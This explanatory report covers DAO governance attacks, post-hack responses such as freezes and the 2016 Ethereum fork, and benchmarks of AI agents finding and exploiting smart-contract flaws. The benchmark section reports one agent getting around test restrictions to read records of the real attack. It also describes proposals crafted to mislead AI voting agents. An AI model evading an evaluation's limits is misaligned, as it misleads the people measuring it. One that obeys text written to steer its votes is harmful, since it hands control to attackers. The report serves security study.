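### What past attacks have in common

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents on four blockchains up to 2024 and sorted them by method. Eight combined more than one method.

| Method | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Buying, borrowing or already holding many tokens | 14 |
| Misleading voters or exploiting their inattention | 9 |
| Flaws in the code | 9 |
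| Paying for votes | 4 |

Almost all the serious problems that auditors had reported in advance were flaws in code, so a DAO could pass an audit and still be cheap to take over. Feichtinger and colleagues compiled their sample by searching the web and asking experts, and it includes accidents and failed attempts. It shows how attackers have targeted DAOs, but not how likely a given DAO is to be attacked.

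The same survey found that an average of only 5% of all tokens took part in recent votes. In six of the 26 DAOs, at least one account held more tokens than all holders together had delegated, so its owner could have taken control just by delegating them. Hifi Finance, one of the six, had three such accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*, a last-minute vote in October 2026 gave an attacker control of Hifi, and about $1 million of collateral was moved. There is no evidence that any of the three accounts was involved. The survey had valued Hifi's treasury at zero, excluding its own tokens, which suggests that a DAO with an empty treasury can still be worth attacking if its votes control other people's deposits.

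### Making control harder to take

A snapshot of token balances before voting begins stops flash loans, because the borrower must return the tokens in the same transaction. It doesn't stop someone who buys early. Auditors of the voting system Snapshot X objected to a snapshot taken just before each proposal appeared, since only the proposer would know when to buy. A later snapshot gives other holders time to delegate their tokens, but it also gives the attacker time to buy more. In either case, people who join after the snapshot can't vote on the proposal.

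Curve gives more votes to people who lock up their tokens for longer, up to four years:

votes = tokens × remaining lock time / 4 years

To get 600,000 votes, an attacker would have to lock 600,000 tokens for four years or about 125 million for a week. Someone who locks tokens for years cannot sell them before the price collapses, so the attack costs much more. But honest holders can't sell either, and early investors may keep control long after their interests have diverged from everyone else's. Balancer used a similar system, but it did not prevent the conflict with Humpy, who was willing to lock up millions of dollars.

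A quorum sets a minimum price for control. Compound's quorum of 400,000 votes would have cost about $19 million at the July 2024 price. But a high quorum also blocks legitimate decisions if holders lose interest. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the lending protocol Abracadabra cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth roughly $26,000, so that it could pass a plan to shut down.

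Delays help only if someone is watching for malicious proposals. In August 2026, Binance's monitoring system caught a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours left, according to *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026). Where anyone can cancel a proposal once its author no longer holds the minimum number of tokens, a longer timelock also forces an attacker to keep those tokens, and risk a fall in their price, for longer. However, longer timelocks also slow down repairs.

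A veto can stop a proposal that has already won. After the dispute with Humpy, Compound gave a group of key holders the power to cancel malicious proposals. According to Tally, the DAO must renew this power periodically. ENS, a naming service for blockchain accounts, created a similar council. In a request for payment published by ENS, the team behind the council estimated that it had prevented a potential loss of about $150 million, though the team had reason to make the figure large. Veto holders can also block decisions they merely dislike. In 2021, a proposal to take over the lender Venus won its vote after its author promised supporters $29 million in tokens. Developers cancelled it, which protected the protocol but also showed that its voters did not have the final say.

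A veto is the strongest of these defenses against a determined buyer, because the others mostly raise the price. It also gives up the most of what a DAO is supposed to offer. Limiting what any single vote can do is a useful compromise. If the DAO in the example could spend only 100,000 coins per proposal, an attacker who had paid 690,000 for votes would need to win seven times without anyone responding to recover that amount.

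### Cheap votes, identities and attention

DAOs count tokens instead of people because accounts carry no names. Some reformers would rather give each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens, which reduces the power of large holders. Under that rule, someone with 10,000 tokens in one account has 100 votes, but splitting the tokens equally among 100 accounts gives them 10 votes per account, or 1,000 in total. If software can easily create convincing identities, whoever creates the most could take control of a system that counts people, just as someone could take control of a token-based system by buying or borrowing enough tokens. Checking identities would help, but someone would have to do it, and voters would have to give up their anonymity.

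DAO members also have limited attention. In 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to Synthetify, an inactive DAO, over two months. Nobody else voted on them, so the attacker hid a theft in a later proposal. AI agents could produce far more such proposals, with plausible explanations and supportive comments, and human members would still have to read each one.

AI agents could also read proposals. An agent that watched the ledger directly would not have depended on the chat bot that failed at Build Finance, and it could compare each proposal's code with its description. If agents voted on behalf of absentee holders and raised turnout from 5% to 50%, the attacker in the example would need more than 5 million tokens, but the pool holds only 3 million. However, if most of those agents ran on the same model, a proposal written to mislead that model could win their votes,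 and the attacker would need only the minimum number of tokens required to submit it.

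## Pausing, rescuing and reversing after an attack

A DAO with a timelock may have two days to stop a malicious proposal. Other attacks usually give defenders far less time, and the strongest responses need many people to agree.

### How much time defenders have

Zhou and colleagues found that 56% of attacks were not atomic. In many of these, the attacker put a contract on the blockchain and used it later. Zhou and colleagues call the interval the rescue time frame. The attack's code is already public during this time, so a defender could in principle work out what it will do and block the attack. The interval averaged about an hour for attacks on a protocol's design. For an attack on Formation.Fi, it lasted about 25 days.

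Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that could analyze such contracts in time, and they suggest this may be why attackers had not combined the two steps. An attacker who expects to be watched can create the contract and use it in one transaction. The window therefore existed partly because no defenders were using it, and the 56%, from data that end in April 2022, is a poor guide to how many attacks they could stop today.

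Most victims also reacted slowly once an attack began. Of 183 victims, 87 had an emergency pause, and 51 of those used it within 48 hours, but only one used it within the first hour. Some teams are now much faster. KelpDAO paused its contracts 46 minutes after the April 2026 theft, and K3 Capital took 40 minutes, but by then almost all the money was gone. A quick response now does more to block second attempts and intercept money as it leaves than to prevent the first loss.

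Zhou and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the incidents they studied. Better responses after an attack were associated with less harm, but there was no strong evidence that audits or a pause function reduced harm. But the model covers only protocols that suffered an incident, so it misses any attacks that audits prevented. In a separate comparison of 776 protocols, attackers had attacked 4% of the audited ones and 15% of the others. Careful teams are more likely to pay for an audit, so audits may explain only part of that gap.

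The main responses differ in who has to agree to them, which affects how long they take.

| Response | Who has to agree | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | Nobody at the time | – | None |
| Pause | A team or a few key holders | KelpDAO, 2026 | 46 minutes |
| White-hat rescue | The rescuers | The DAO, 2016 | 4 days |
| Negotiation | The attacker | Euler, 2023 | 3 weeks |
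| Freeze by validators | Validators with over a third of the stake | Cetus, 2025 | Hours |
| Freeze by a council | 9 of 12 members | Arbitrum, 2026 | 58 hours |
| Change to the ledger | Most of the network | The DAO, 2016 | 33 days |

### Automatic limits and pauses

A contract can limit how much money leaves in a given period. If KelpDAO's bridge had allowed no more than 10% of its reserve to leave in any 60 minutes, the attacker could have taken at most 11,672 rsETH (about $29 million) before the pause, instead of 116,500.

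The limit would also have applied to honest customers. Someone who owned a fifth of the reserve would have needed more than an hour to withdraw it, and customers rushing to withdraw would compete with the thief for the same allowance. A troublemaker could also use up the allowance on purpose by withdrawing money and depositing it again.

A pause needs a person to notice the attack and usually a few others to approve. At Aave, five of nine key holders can freeze a market, and Galaxy Research reports that they took 77 minutes to freeze rsETH after the KelpDAO theft.

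A pause doesn't recover stolen money, and it can hurt innocent users. If a lending protocol stops repayments as well as new loans, a borrower can't protect a weakening position, and bots may liquidate it as soon as the pause ends. But a key that can only pause a protocol is less dangerous than one that can move its money, so the protocol can give the pause key to a smaller group that acts faster.

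### Bounties and safe harbor

Paying people to report flaws is cheaper than recovering stolen money. Immunefi, which runs bounty programs for many protocols, had paid out more than $100 million by mid-2024. The largest payment was $10 million in 2022, for a flaw in the bridge Wormhole, which had lost about $320 million to a different flaw weeks earlier.

Once an attack is under way, a white hat can use the same flaw to take the remaining money before the attacker does. The rescuer has to trust the protocol's team not to treat this as theft. In 2024 the Security Alliance, a nonprofit that also runs an emergency hotline staffed by volunteer experts, published a safe-harbor agreement to reduce this risk. A protocol adopts the agreement in advance, naming the contracts it covers, the address where rescuers must send the money and the reward they will receive. The protocol also promises not to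 pursue rescuers who follow the terms, though this doesn't bind prosecutors. The agreement applies only to flaws that someone is already exploiting, so it doesn't protect a person who breaks into a protocol that isn't under attack and then asks for a reward.

Before its 2025 loss, Balancer had adopted the agreement, offering a reward of 10%, up to $1 million per rescue. White hats and Balancer's own helpers saved about $8 million. StakeWise, which issues a token that represents staked ether, recovered nearly $20 million more because its emergency key holders could take its tokens back from the attacker. Most of the recovered money therefore came from an issuer's power over its own token rather than from rescues.

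Protocols often offer thieves the same 10% after an attack, as Hydration did in December 2026. For a $200 million theft, that would be $20 million, twice the largest reward Immunefi's programs had paid for reporting a flaw. Someone who finds a serious flaw may therefore earn more by taking the money and negotiating than by reporting the flaw, though with a much greater risk of prison.

### Euler's negotiation

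On 13 March 2023, an attacker used flash loans and the missing collateral check to take about $197 million from Euler. The company behind the protocol sent the attacker messages in blockchain transactions and offered to let the attacker keep 10%. When the attacker did not agree, the company announced a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest.

The attacker first sent about 1,000 ether to Tornado Cash and 100 to an account linked to North Korean hackers. But on 18 March they returned 3,000 ether, and a week later more than 50,000. In early April, Euler announced that it had received all the money that could be recovered. Ether's price had risen since the theft, so the returned assets were now worth more, about $240 million. In one message, the attacker apologized for having "messed with others' money".

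Suppose an attacker holds V dollars and may keep a share b by returning the rest. If they refuse, they have a chance k of keeping everything. Otherwise they lose the money and suffer a punishment that they would pay F dollars to avoid. Returning the money is the better choice if

b · V > k · V − (1 − k) · F

With V at $197 million, b at 10% and a 50% chance of escape, the attacker should return the money only if F is above $158 million. A 10% bounty is not enough for an attacker who fears punishment less than that, so an offer like Euler's depends heavily on a credible threat of arrest. Guilt may also have mattered, but it is not in the formula.

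An attacker working for a government beyond the reach of foreign police has little reason to negotiate the return of stolen funds. After the KelpDAO theft, which investigators attribute to North Korea, the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun publicly asked the hacker how much they wanted, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026). Within days the attacker was moving ether to new accounts, apparently to launder it.

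Attackers deciding whether to negotiate also have to consider that a protocol can waive only its own claims. Mango's DAO agreed in its settlement not to seek criminal charges against Avraham Eisenberg, but US prosecutors still charged him.

### Freezes by issuers and validators

Issuers can freeze some stolen assets. After the Binance theft of October 2026, Tether froze 971 million of its dollar coins 37 minutes after the main withdrawals, and Circle froze 823 million three minutes later. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing TRM Labs, reports that the attacker still had about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Binance had recovered or frozen about $2.86 billion, or 45% of the loss, by 1 December.

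Validators can have a similar effect by refusing to process a thief's transactions. On 22 May 2025, Cetus, the largest exchange on the blockchain Sui, lost about $223 million because of a faulty check on very large numbers in its pricing code. The attacker moved around $60 million to Ethereum. Within hours, Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from the attacker's accounts, which trapped the remaining $162 million.

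A transaction on Sui takes effect only if validators with more than two thirds of the stake (the coins deposited to back validators) approve it. A group with just over a third can therefore block an account but can't take its money. To return the $162 million, validators had to adopt a software change that moved it without the attacker's signature. Sui put the change to a vote, and 90.9% of the stake was voted in favor. The money went to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the auditor OtterSec. Cetus reopened in June with the recovered money, its own reserves and a loan from the foundation, although some pools still held less than before the theft.

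The freeze worked because a fairly small set of validators could coordinate quickly and most of the money was still on Sui. The validators could not freeze the $60 million that had moved to Ethereum.

### Arbitrum's freeze

In April 2026, the KelpDAO attacker held about 75,700 ether on Ethereum and 30,766 on Arbitrum. Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council, which token holders elect, can change Arbitrum's core contracts without delay. Late on 20 April, New York time, nine members voted to move the attacker's ether on Arbitrum, worth about $71 million, to an address where only a vote of Arbitrum's DAO can release it. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates this to 21 April, but The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* places the public announcement on the night of Monday 20 April.

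Because the council had no function for freezing an account, it temporarily changed the contract that carries messages from Ethereum, made a transfer in the attacker's name without the attacker's key, and restored the contract, all in one atomic transaction. It recovered about 29% of the attacker's ether. Galaxy Research notes that the attacker began moving funds to new accounts immediately afterwards, and on Ethereum no council could intervene.

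The council acted without a public vote. Particle News reports that insiders feared a vote would alert the attacker, who could have moved the ether in minutes. Griff Green, a council member, told critics that the decision followed "countless hours" of debate and that not every member had supported it. Arbitrum said law enforcement had provided information about the attacker's identity.

In a forum reply to the council's notice, one participant thanked the council but asked when it may act this way, whether authorities must request the action, and what prevents abuse. Another pointed out that there were no published criteria and wrote that "governance shouldn't rely on luck".

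### DeFi United and the rival claim

Aave led a fund called DeFi United to cover the losses caused by the theft from KelpDAO. index.vn (2026) reports that the fund raised over $300 million in ether, well above the roughly $190 million of bad debt at Aave. Contributors had no legal duty to pay, but many of them depended on the same lenders and tokens. The frozen ether was to be the largest single contribution, and Arbitrum's DAO voted to hand it over.

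On 1 May, Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, obtained an order that stopped the transfer. Unchained puts their claims at more than $877 million, excluding interest. They argued that if North Korea had stolen the ether, it was now North Korean property that could be used to pay them. Gerstein served the papers by posting them in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the DAO forum's discussion about releasing the money.

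The evidence of the attacker's identity had helped justify the freeze, and it now supported a claim against the theft's victims. Aave responded that North Korea's involvement was speculation. Its founder, Stani Kulechov, said the money belonged to the users it was stolen from.

Judge Garnett let the DAO send the ether to Aave but refused to lift the restriction, so Aave could not sell or move the ether without the court's permission. The Defiant describes the ruling as procedural because it left open whether the creditors could take the ether. According to ForkLog, the court papers also treated the DAO as a general partnership. Under American law, partners can be personally liable for a partnership's debts, so this label could make token holders more cautious about voting on seized money.

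### The DAO and the split of Ethereum

The most drastic response came in Ethereum's first year. In the spring of 2016, The DAO, an investment fund whose members would choose projects by token vote, raised about 12 million ether. This was worth around $150 million and made up roughly 14% of all ether in existence.

A member who disagreed with the majority could leave with their share and start a separate fund under the same rules. The DAO's contract sent the departing member's ether before updating its record of what they owned. If the recipient was itself a contract, it could trigger another withdrawal when the ether arrived, and The DAO would pay again based on the old record. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy, and the locks in Curve's pools were meant to prevent it.

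On 17 June, an attacker used the flaw to move 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into a separate fund. The DAO's rules kept the money there for several weeks. This waiting period was meant for another purpose, but it gave everyone else time to respond.

Four days later, a group of volunteers used the same flaw to take more than 7 million of the remaining ether. They included Griff Green, who voted on Arbitrum's freeze ten years later. But the rescued ether sat in funds that ran the same faulty code, where the attacker could still pursue it. The volunteers could also pursue the attacker's share, so the contest had no obvious end.

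Developers then proposed a freeze, in which miners would reject any transaction that took money from The DAO or its offshoots. Shortly before it was due to start, researchers found that miners would have to run a transaction to discover whether it touched The DAO, and couldn't collect a fee if they then rejected it. Anyone could therefore make miners run long computations for free by having them touch The DAO at the end, so the developers dropped the plan. Sui's validators avoided this problem in 2025 because they could reject the attacker's transactions by sender, before running them.

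The remaining option was to change the ledger directly. On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its offshoots to a refund contract, where members could exchange their tokens for ether. The software left the old blocks unchanged. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, it replaced the state s with a state s′ that no valid transaction could have produced.

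Accounts holding only about 5% of all ether took part in an informal poll beforehand, and those with 87% of that ether supported the change. Opponents argued that The DAO's terms made its code the final authority, so the attacker had only used the contract as written. Some miners kept running the old software, and their version of the blockchain survived as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both blockchains, and the attacker kept the 3.6 million coins on Ethereum Classic.

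The split left the smaller network with far less computing power to protect it, and in 2019 and 2020 attackers rewrote parts of its history to spend coins twice.

Ethereum has not altered its ledger to recover funds since 2016. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a program that many wallets relied on, locking up more than 500,000 ether. Restoring access would not have taken money from anyone, but a proposal to do so lost an informal poll and went no further. A change like the one in 2016 would now affect thousands of contracts and loans that did not exist then, and the issuers of dollar-pegged stablecoins would have to decide which version of the ledger to honor.

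### A power to recover and to seize

The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* sets out the main arguments about the council's power. Supporters say a system that can return stolen money should do so. They add that the council left ordinary users alone and could not spend the ether itself. Critics reply that if a council can freeze stolen funds, someone can force it to freeze any user's funds.

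The critics are right that a court can compel the use of such powers. In February 2023, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis, a company that ran a DeFi service, to help recover assets from the person who had robbed Wormhole. Oasis's key holders used their power to change its contracts to take about $140 million, after repaying a loan. Neither this case nor Arbitrum's freeze is evidence that courts will use these powers against ordinary users, but the contracts would not prevent it.

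An attacker might also steal the power to intervene. Drift lost $285 million on 1 April 2026, which Galaxy Research attributes to a six-month infiltration that ended in the compromise of an administrative key. The loss was about four times what Arbitrum's council recovered later that month. Arbitrum's council needs nine of twelve signatures to act, which makes such a theft much harder, but an attacker who obtained nine keys could change any of Arbitrum's core contracts.

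The council has since used its power again. In May 2026 it repaired a flaw in a governance contract before anyone lost money, according to a second notice, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). On 30 October it froze 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens from the Binance theft, as Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports. Together they were worth about $31 million. A court in Abu Dhabi has since given those holding money from that theft six weeks to hand it over, and Basis Desk lists the Arbitrum Foundation among the parties affected.

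A sensible compromise is to let a small group freeze money under published criteria, but require a wider vote to release it. Arbitrum followed the first part of this in April, when its council froze money and left the release to a wider vote. The council did so by choice, since no rule limits its power to change contracts in this way. Galaxy Research notes that no major rollup has yet reached the stage of development at which its council would lose this power.

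### When nobody can intervene

Tornado Cash shows the risk of having no such power. Its users deposit coins in a shared pool and later withdraw them with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they made one of the deposits but not which one. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that BN254, the mathematical curve these proofs rely on, "should now be treated as insecure". They did not explain the weakness or estimate the cost of an attack. White reports that Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, saw a "material chance" that someone could drain Tornado Cash with one forged proof.

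*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that today's computers could exploit the weakness, but that it does not affect Ethereum itself or ordinary wallets. White reports that Tornado Cash holds about $491 million, while CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) gives $444 million for Tornado Cash's four pools.

Nobody can repair or pause these contracts. The foundation could only tell users to withdraw over the following weeks and advise them, "do not panic and do not rush". But leaving early is safer for each depositor, because a forged withdrawal could empty the pool at any time. Some depositors may not hear the warning.

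The same rigidity had protected these depositors in May 2023, when an attacker took over Tornado Cash's DAO and gained control of its voting tokens but could not change the main pools. A council with the power to repair the pools in 2026 would have been another target for that attacker or for a court.

A white hat could still try to take the money before a thief does, as the volunteers did at The DAO. The DAO's ledger showed who owned each share, but Tornado Cash hides that information, so a rescuer would also need a safe way for depositors to prove which money was theirs.

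## AI agents as attackers, defenders and targets

Anyone can read the contracts on a public blockchain, but finding a flaw in one used to take scarce skills and a lot of time. Balancer's rounding error was publicly visible for four years before somebody exploited it. Using an AI agent to search a small contract for flaws now costs about a dollar, and researchers have measured how often agents find flaws, exploit them to steal funds, and repair them.

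### Simulated thefts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues in research programs run by Anthropic and the training organization MATS published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent gets the source code, a private copy of the blockchain from before the theft, a million units of the blockchain's currency and one hour. It succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 units more than it started with.

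Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the contracts, for simulated thefts of $550.1 million. But the models may have read about many of the attacks in their training data. On 34 incidents that happened after their training cutoffs, three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) together succeeded on 19 and took up to $4.6 million. Two of the contracts accounted for 92% of that sum.

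Xiao and colleagues also looked for new flaws by giving Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 copies of 2,849 recent contracts on BNB Smart Chain with no known problems. Both agents found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. In one contract, a function that should only have estimated rewards also added tokens to the caller's balance. In the other, anyone could claim fees meant for somebody else. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218.

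If v is the share of contracts with a flaw that the agent can exploit, V the average amount it can take and c the cost of searching one contract, an attacker makes money when

v · V > c

Here v was 2 in 2,849 and V was $1,847, so the average contract brought in $1.30 and cost $1.22 to search. Costs are falling, however. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model processed to produce a successful exploit fell by 70.2%. If the cost of searching fell as much, an attacker would break even on flaws worth about $520 each instead of $1,738.

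Both flaws were real, but the researchers could not reach either developer. While they arranged a rescue for the first contract, an anonymous white hat recovered the money and returned it to its owners. An attacker stole about $1,000 from the second contract four days after the agents found its flaw. Other people were evidently searching the same obscure contracts, with or without AI.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the benchmark in May with 12 incidents reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users, exploited all 12. It stole $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-highest total. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount Anthropic's models could steal had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5.

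That growth rate is an unreliable measure of skill, because one contract holding a lot of money can dominate the total. But skill explains some of the difference between models. On one contract that both could exploit, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 looked for every pool that the same flaw affected.

### Why the tests disagree

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a benchmark built with the investment firm Paradigm. It tests AI agents on smart contract flaws from 40 audits, mostly public competitions in which auditors race to find bugs. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that the best scores at the benchmark's release in February were 72% for exploiting flaws, 45.6% for finding them and 41.5% for fixing them. OpenAI now lists 117 flaws, down from 120, and a top exploit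 score of 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which is about six months older than the leading model.

OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of the collection and concluded that at least four flaws labeled "high severity" could not be exploited. It also warned that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. The test contracts run on an empty local blockchain, so an agent doesn't have to deal with real markets.

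Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tried to remove these advantages. They collected 22 real incidents from after the release of every model they tested. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of its 20 graded incidents. Five agents then each tried to exploit all 22, with six hours per attempt, and all 110 attempts failed. Agents spent most of the time reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failed transactions. *EVMbench* had concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle, but here the agents found many flaws they could not exploit.

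Less than three months later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 12 out of 12. A better model doesn't fully explain this, because Opus 4.5 had already exploited 13 of 20 recent incidents in SCONE-bench, while the newer Opus 4.6 exploited none in Peng and colleagues' March test. The test conditions also differed. SCONE-bench gave its agents a large sum to trade with and, in the May version, counted the best of eight attempts. The agents in the March test had to raise the funds for an attack themselves, often by combining flash loans with several other steps, and this was one of the things they failed at.

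a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* reports a test of 20 past price manipulations on Ethereum, using GPT-5.4. The agent succeeded on 10 at first, but it had been looking up the real attacks in later transaction records. When the researchers cut off that access, it succeeded on 2. They then gave it written guidance based on the same 20 attacks, and it succeeded on 14.

In every failed case, the agent identified the flaw, though the researchers had told it what kind to look for. It then either missed a step or wrongly concluded that the attack wouldn't be profitable. It persisted longer and succeeded more often when the researchers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100. In one case it got around the new restrictions and read the record of the real attack, so scores on past incidents can be too high even when researchers have tried to hide the answers.

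In June 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, published the largest of these tests, with 541 incidents on nine blockchains. Where they could, they switched off the models' safety filters. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. (One results table gives the older GPT-5.2 a patching score of 24.5%, but another gives it 17.5%.)

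The percentages for detection, exploitation and patching measure different things. To score on detection, an agent must name both the type of flaw and the function that contains it. For exploitation, the agent is given this information, and its score is the average share of the original attacker's profit that it takes. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million across 200 incidents, at a cost of $2.39 each, or less than $500 in all. A patch must stop the original attack and still let past legitimate transactions through. GPT-5.5's patches stopped 47.9% of the attacks, but about half of those patches broke something else. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks, mostly by blocking honest users as well, and kept the contract working in only 1.1% of cases.

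Huang and colleagues also found signs of memorization. Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3% on incidents from before 2025 and 20.9% on later ones, which happened too late to be in any of the models' training data. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%, perhaps because a published account of an attack helps more with identifying the flaw than with writing a working program to exploit it.

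| Test | Cases | Help for the agent | Best exploitation result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | 34 incidents after cutoffs | Large starting balance | 19 of 34, by three models together |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Flaws from past audits | Simplified blockchain | 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 new incidents | None | 0 of 110 attempts |
| a16z crypto, 2026 | 20 price manipulations | Type of flaw | 2 of 20, or 14 of 20 with guidance |
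| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 new incidents | Best of eight attempts | 12 of 12 |
| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 200 incidents | Type and location of flaw | 43.7% of the attackers' profit |

By mid-2026, the best agents could carry out many real attacks on their own, though the number depended heavily on the starting conditions. They had more difficulty with complicated price manipulation than with exploiting simple coding mistakes.

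### Whether AI caused the losses of 2026

In April 2026, attackers took about $630 million from crypto projects. On 27 May, Manuel Aráoz, a founder of OpenZeppelin, wrote that he now considered "all of DeFi unsafe". PYMNTS's *Security Chief Warns of AI’s Outsized Threat to DeFi* quotes him calling coding agents "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities" and arguing that defenders have to fix every bug, while an attacker needs only one. Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Immunefi has also blamed AI models for a "vulnerability apocalypse". Both men may be right, but their companies have sold protection against the danger they describe.

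Some evidence suggests that attackers are exploiting old code more often. CertiK counted 73 attacks in the first half of 2026 on flawed code that had been public for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than tripled. The number of old contracts grows every year, but it didn't triple. However, TRM Labs' count of all crypto hacks also rose about two and a half times between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so attacks on old code may have increased only slightly faster than attacks overall.

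Chainalysis found that attackers stole $36.7 million from contracts whose developers never published the source code. A blockchain stores only the compiled program, which people can read only very slowly, so hiding the source used to offer some protection. Language models can work from the compiled version. The largest theft Chainalysis links to this kind of search took $26 million from the protocol Truebit. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that the same account had taken 5 ether from a smaller protocol 12 days earlier, a theft Chainalysis sees as part of a methodical search.

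DL News quotes Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken, who has seen identical attacks tried on many contracts at once and calls this "consistent with scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance". Ordinary bots have run scripts like that for years, so a methodical search doesn't have to involve AI. Mythos Preview's benchmark results show that an AI agent could have carried out 12 of the attacks of 2026, but they don't show whether one did.

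Most of the money was stolen in other ways. Hacken traced 88% of the $764 million stolen in the second quarter to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure, largely because of the thefts from Drift and KelpDAO. CertiK attributed over $444 million, about a third of its total for the first half of the year, to 33 wallet compromises. The Binance theft in October apparently began with an engineer's laptop.

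Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, called the fears a "false alarm". As Cointelegraph reported in July, he pointed out that monthly losses were lower than in earlier years and that the median hack was getting smaller. But cheap searching could also shrink the median by making small targets worth attacking. The two flaws in the SCONE-bench experiment were worth less than $2,000 each on average, and thousands of such thefts would barely change total yearly losses.

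Attackers who steal keys may also use AI. According to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), TRM Labs believes that the attackers in the two big April thefts used AI to choose targets and design their attacks. It bases this at least partly on the thefts' sophistication, which is weak evidence because skilled people with months to prepare could also have carried them out. But AI agents are clearly becoming able to break into company networks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. That network had no active defenders, which is also true of many small crypto companies at night.

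AI has probably increased the number of small attacks on old and obscure contracts. There is no good evidence that it caused most of the year's dollar losses, and investigators may never know, because a transaction looks the same on the ledger whether a person or an AI agent designed it.

### Code that developers can still fix

Developers can run the same agents on their own code before releasing it. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes a test that the audit firm Dedaub published in November 2026. The firm had AI agents audit the code from eight of its past audits without seeing the reports. Those audits had together found 61 serious bugs, and each had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days.

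Six of the audits covered contracts in Solidity, the most common language on Ethereum, and had found 22 serious bugs. The typical agent found 45% of these, up from 23% in a first round in June. Together the agents found 73%, up from 59%. A single short request to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra now did better than the elaborate multi-step systems Dedaub had tested in June. It cost $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with about $756 for the most elaborate system.

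Across all eight audits, the agents found 17 of the 22 bugs that Dedaub rated critical or high, but only 15 of the 39 it rated medium. They tended to miss accounting errors and errors in protocol-specific rules. They also found 16 serious bugs that the human auditors had missed, though none were critical. Dedaub sells audits, so it benefits from concluding that AI is not yet enough on its own. But reporting the 16 bugs its auditors missed does not help it sell audits, and those bugs are a good reason to use both people and agents.

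Aráoz's argument that defenders must fix every bug has some force here. If a protocol has three serious flaws and an agent has an independent 45% chance of finding each, it will find all three only 9% of the time. Even agents that together find 73% of flaws would find all three only 39% of the time.

Developers can be safe from an attacker with the same tools without finding every flaw. If the attacker runs the same agent on the finished code and it performs the same way, it finds nothing the developers haven't already fixed. Developers also have the code first and can search it as often as they like. When search is cheap, defenders who use it before release therefore have the advantage, unless the attacker has a better model or spends much more.

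Attackers can wait for a better model. In Dedaub's test, the agents together found 13 of the 22 Solidity bugs in June and 16 about four months later. A developer who released the code in June, after fixing everything the agents had found, would have left at least three serious bugs for the newer models to find. Developers can avoid this by searching again with each new model, but only if they can still change the contract.

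### Code that nobody can change

Many contracts cannot be patched after release. Of the 541 exploited contracts in CyberChainBench, 153 were designed so that their code could be replaced, and the other 388 (72%) were not. Exploited contracts may not be typical, since permanent ones stay exposed for longer, but anyone who left money in one of those 388 depended on whatever search for flaws was done before release.

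Somebody else can search old contracts in order to rescue the money, but this pays far less than stealing it. With a reward of b times the amount saved, a rescuer breaks even when

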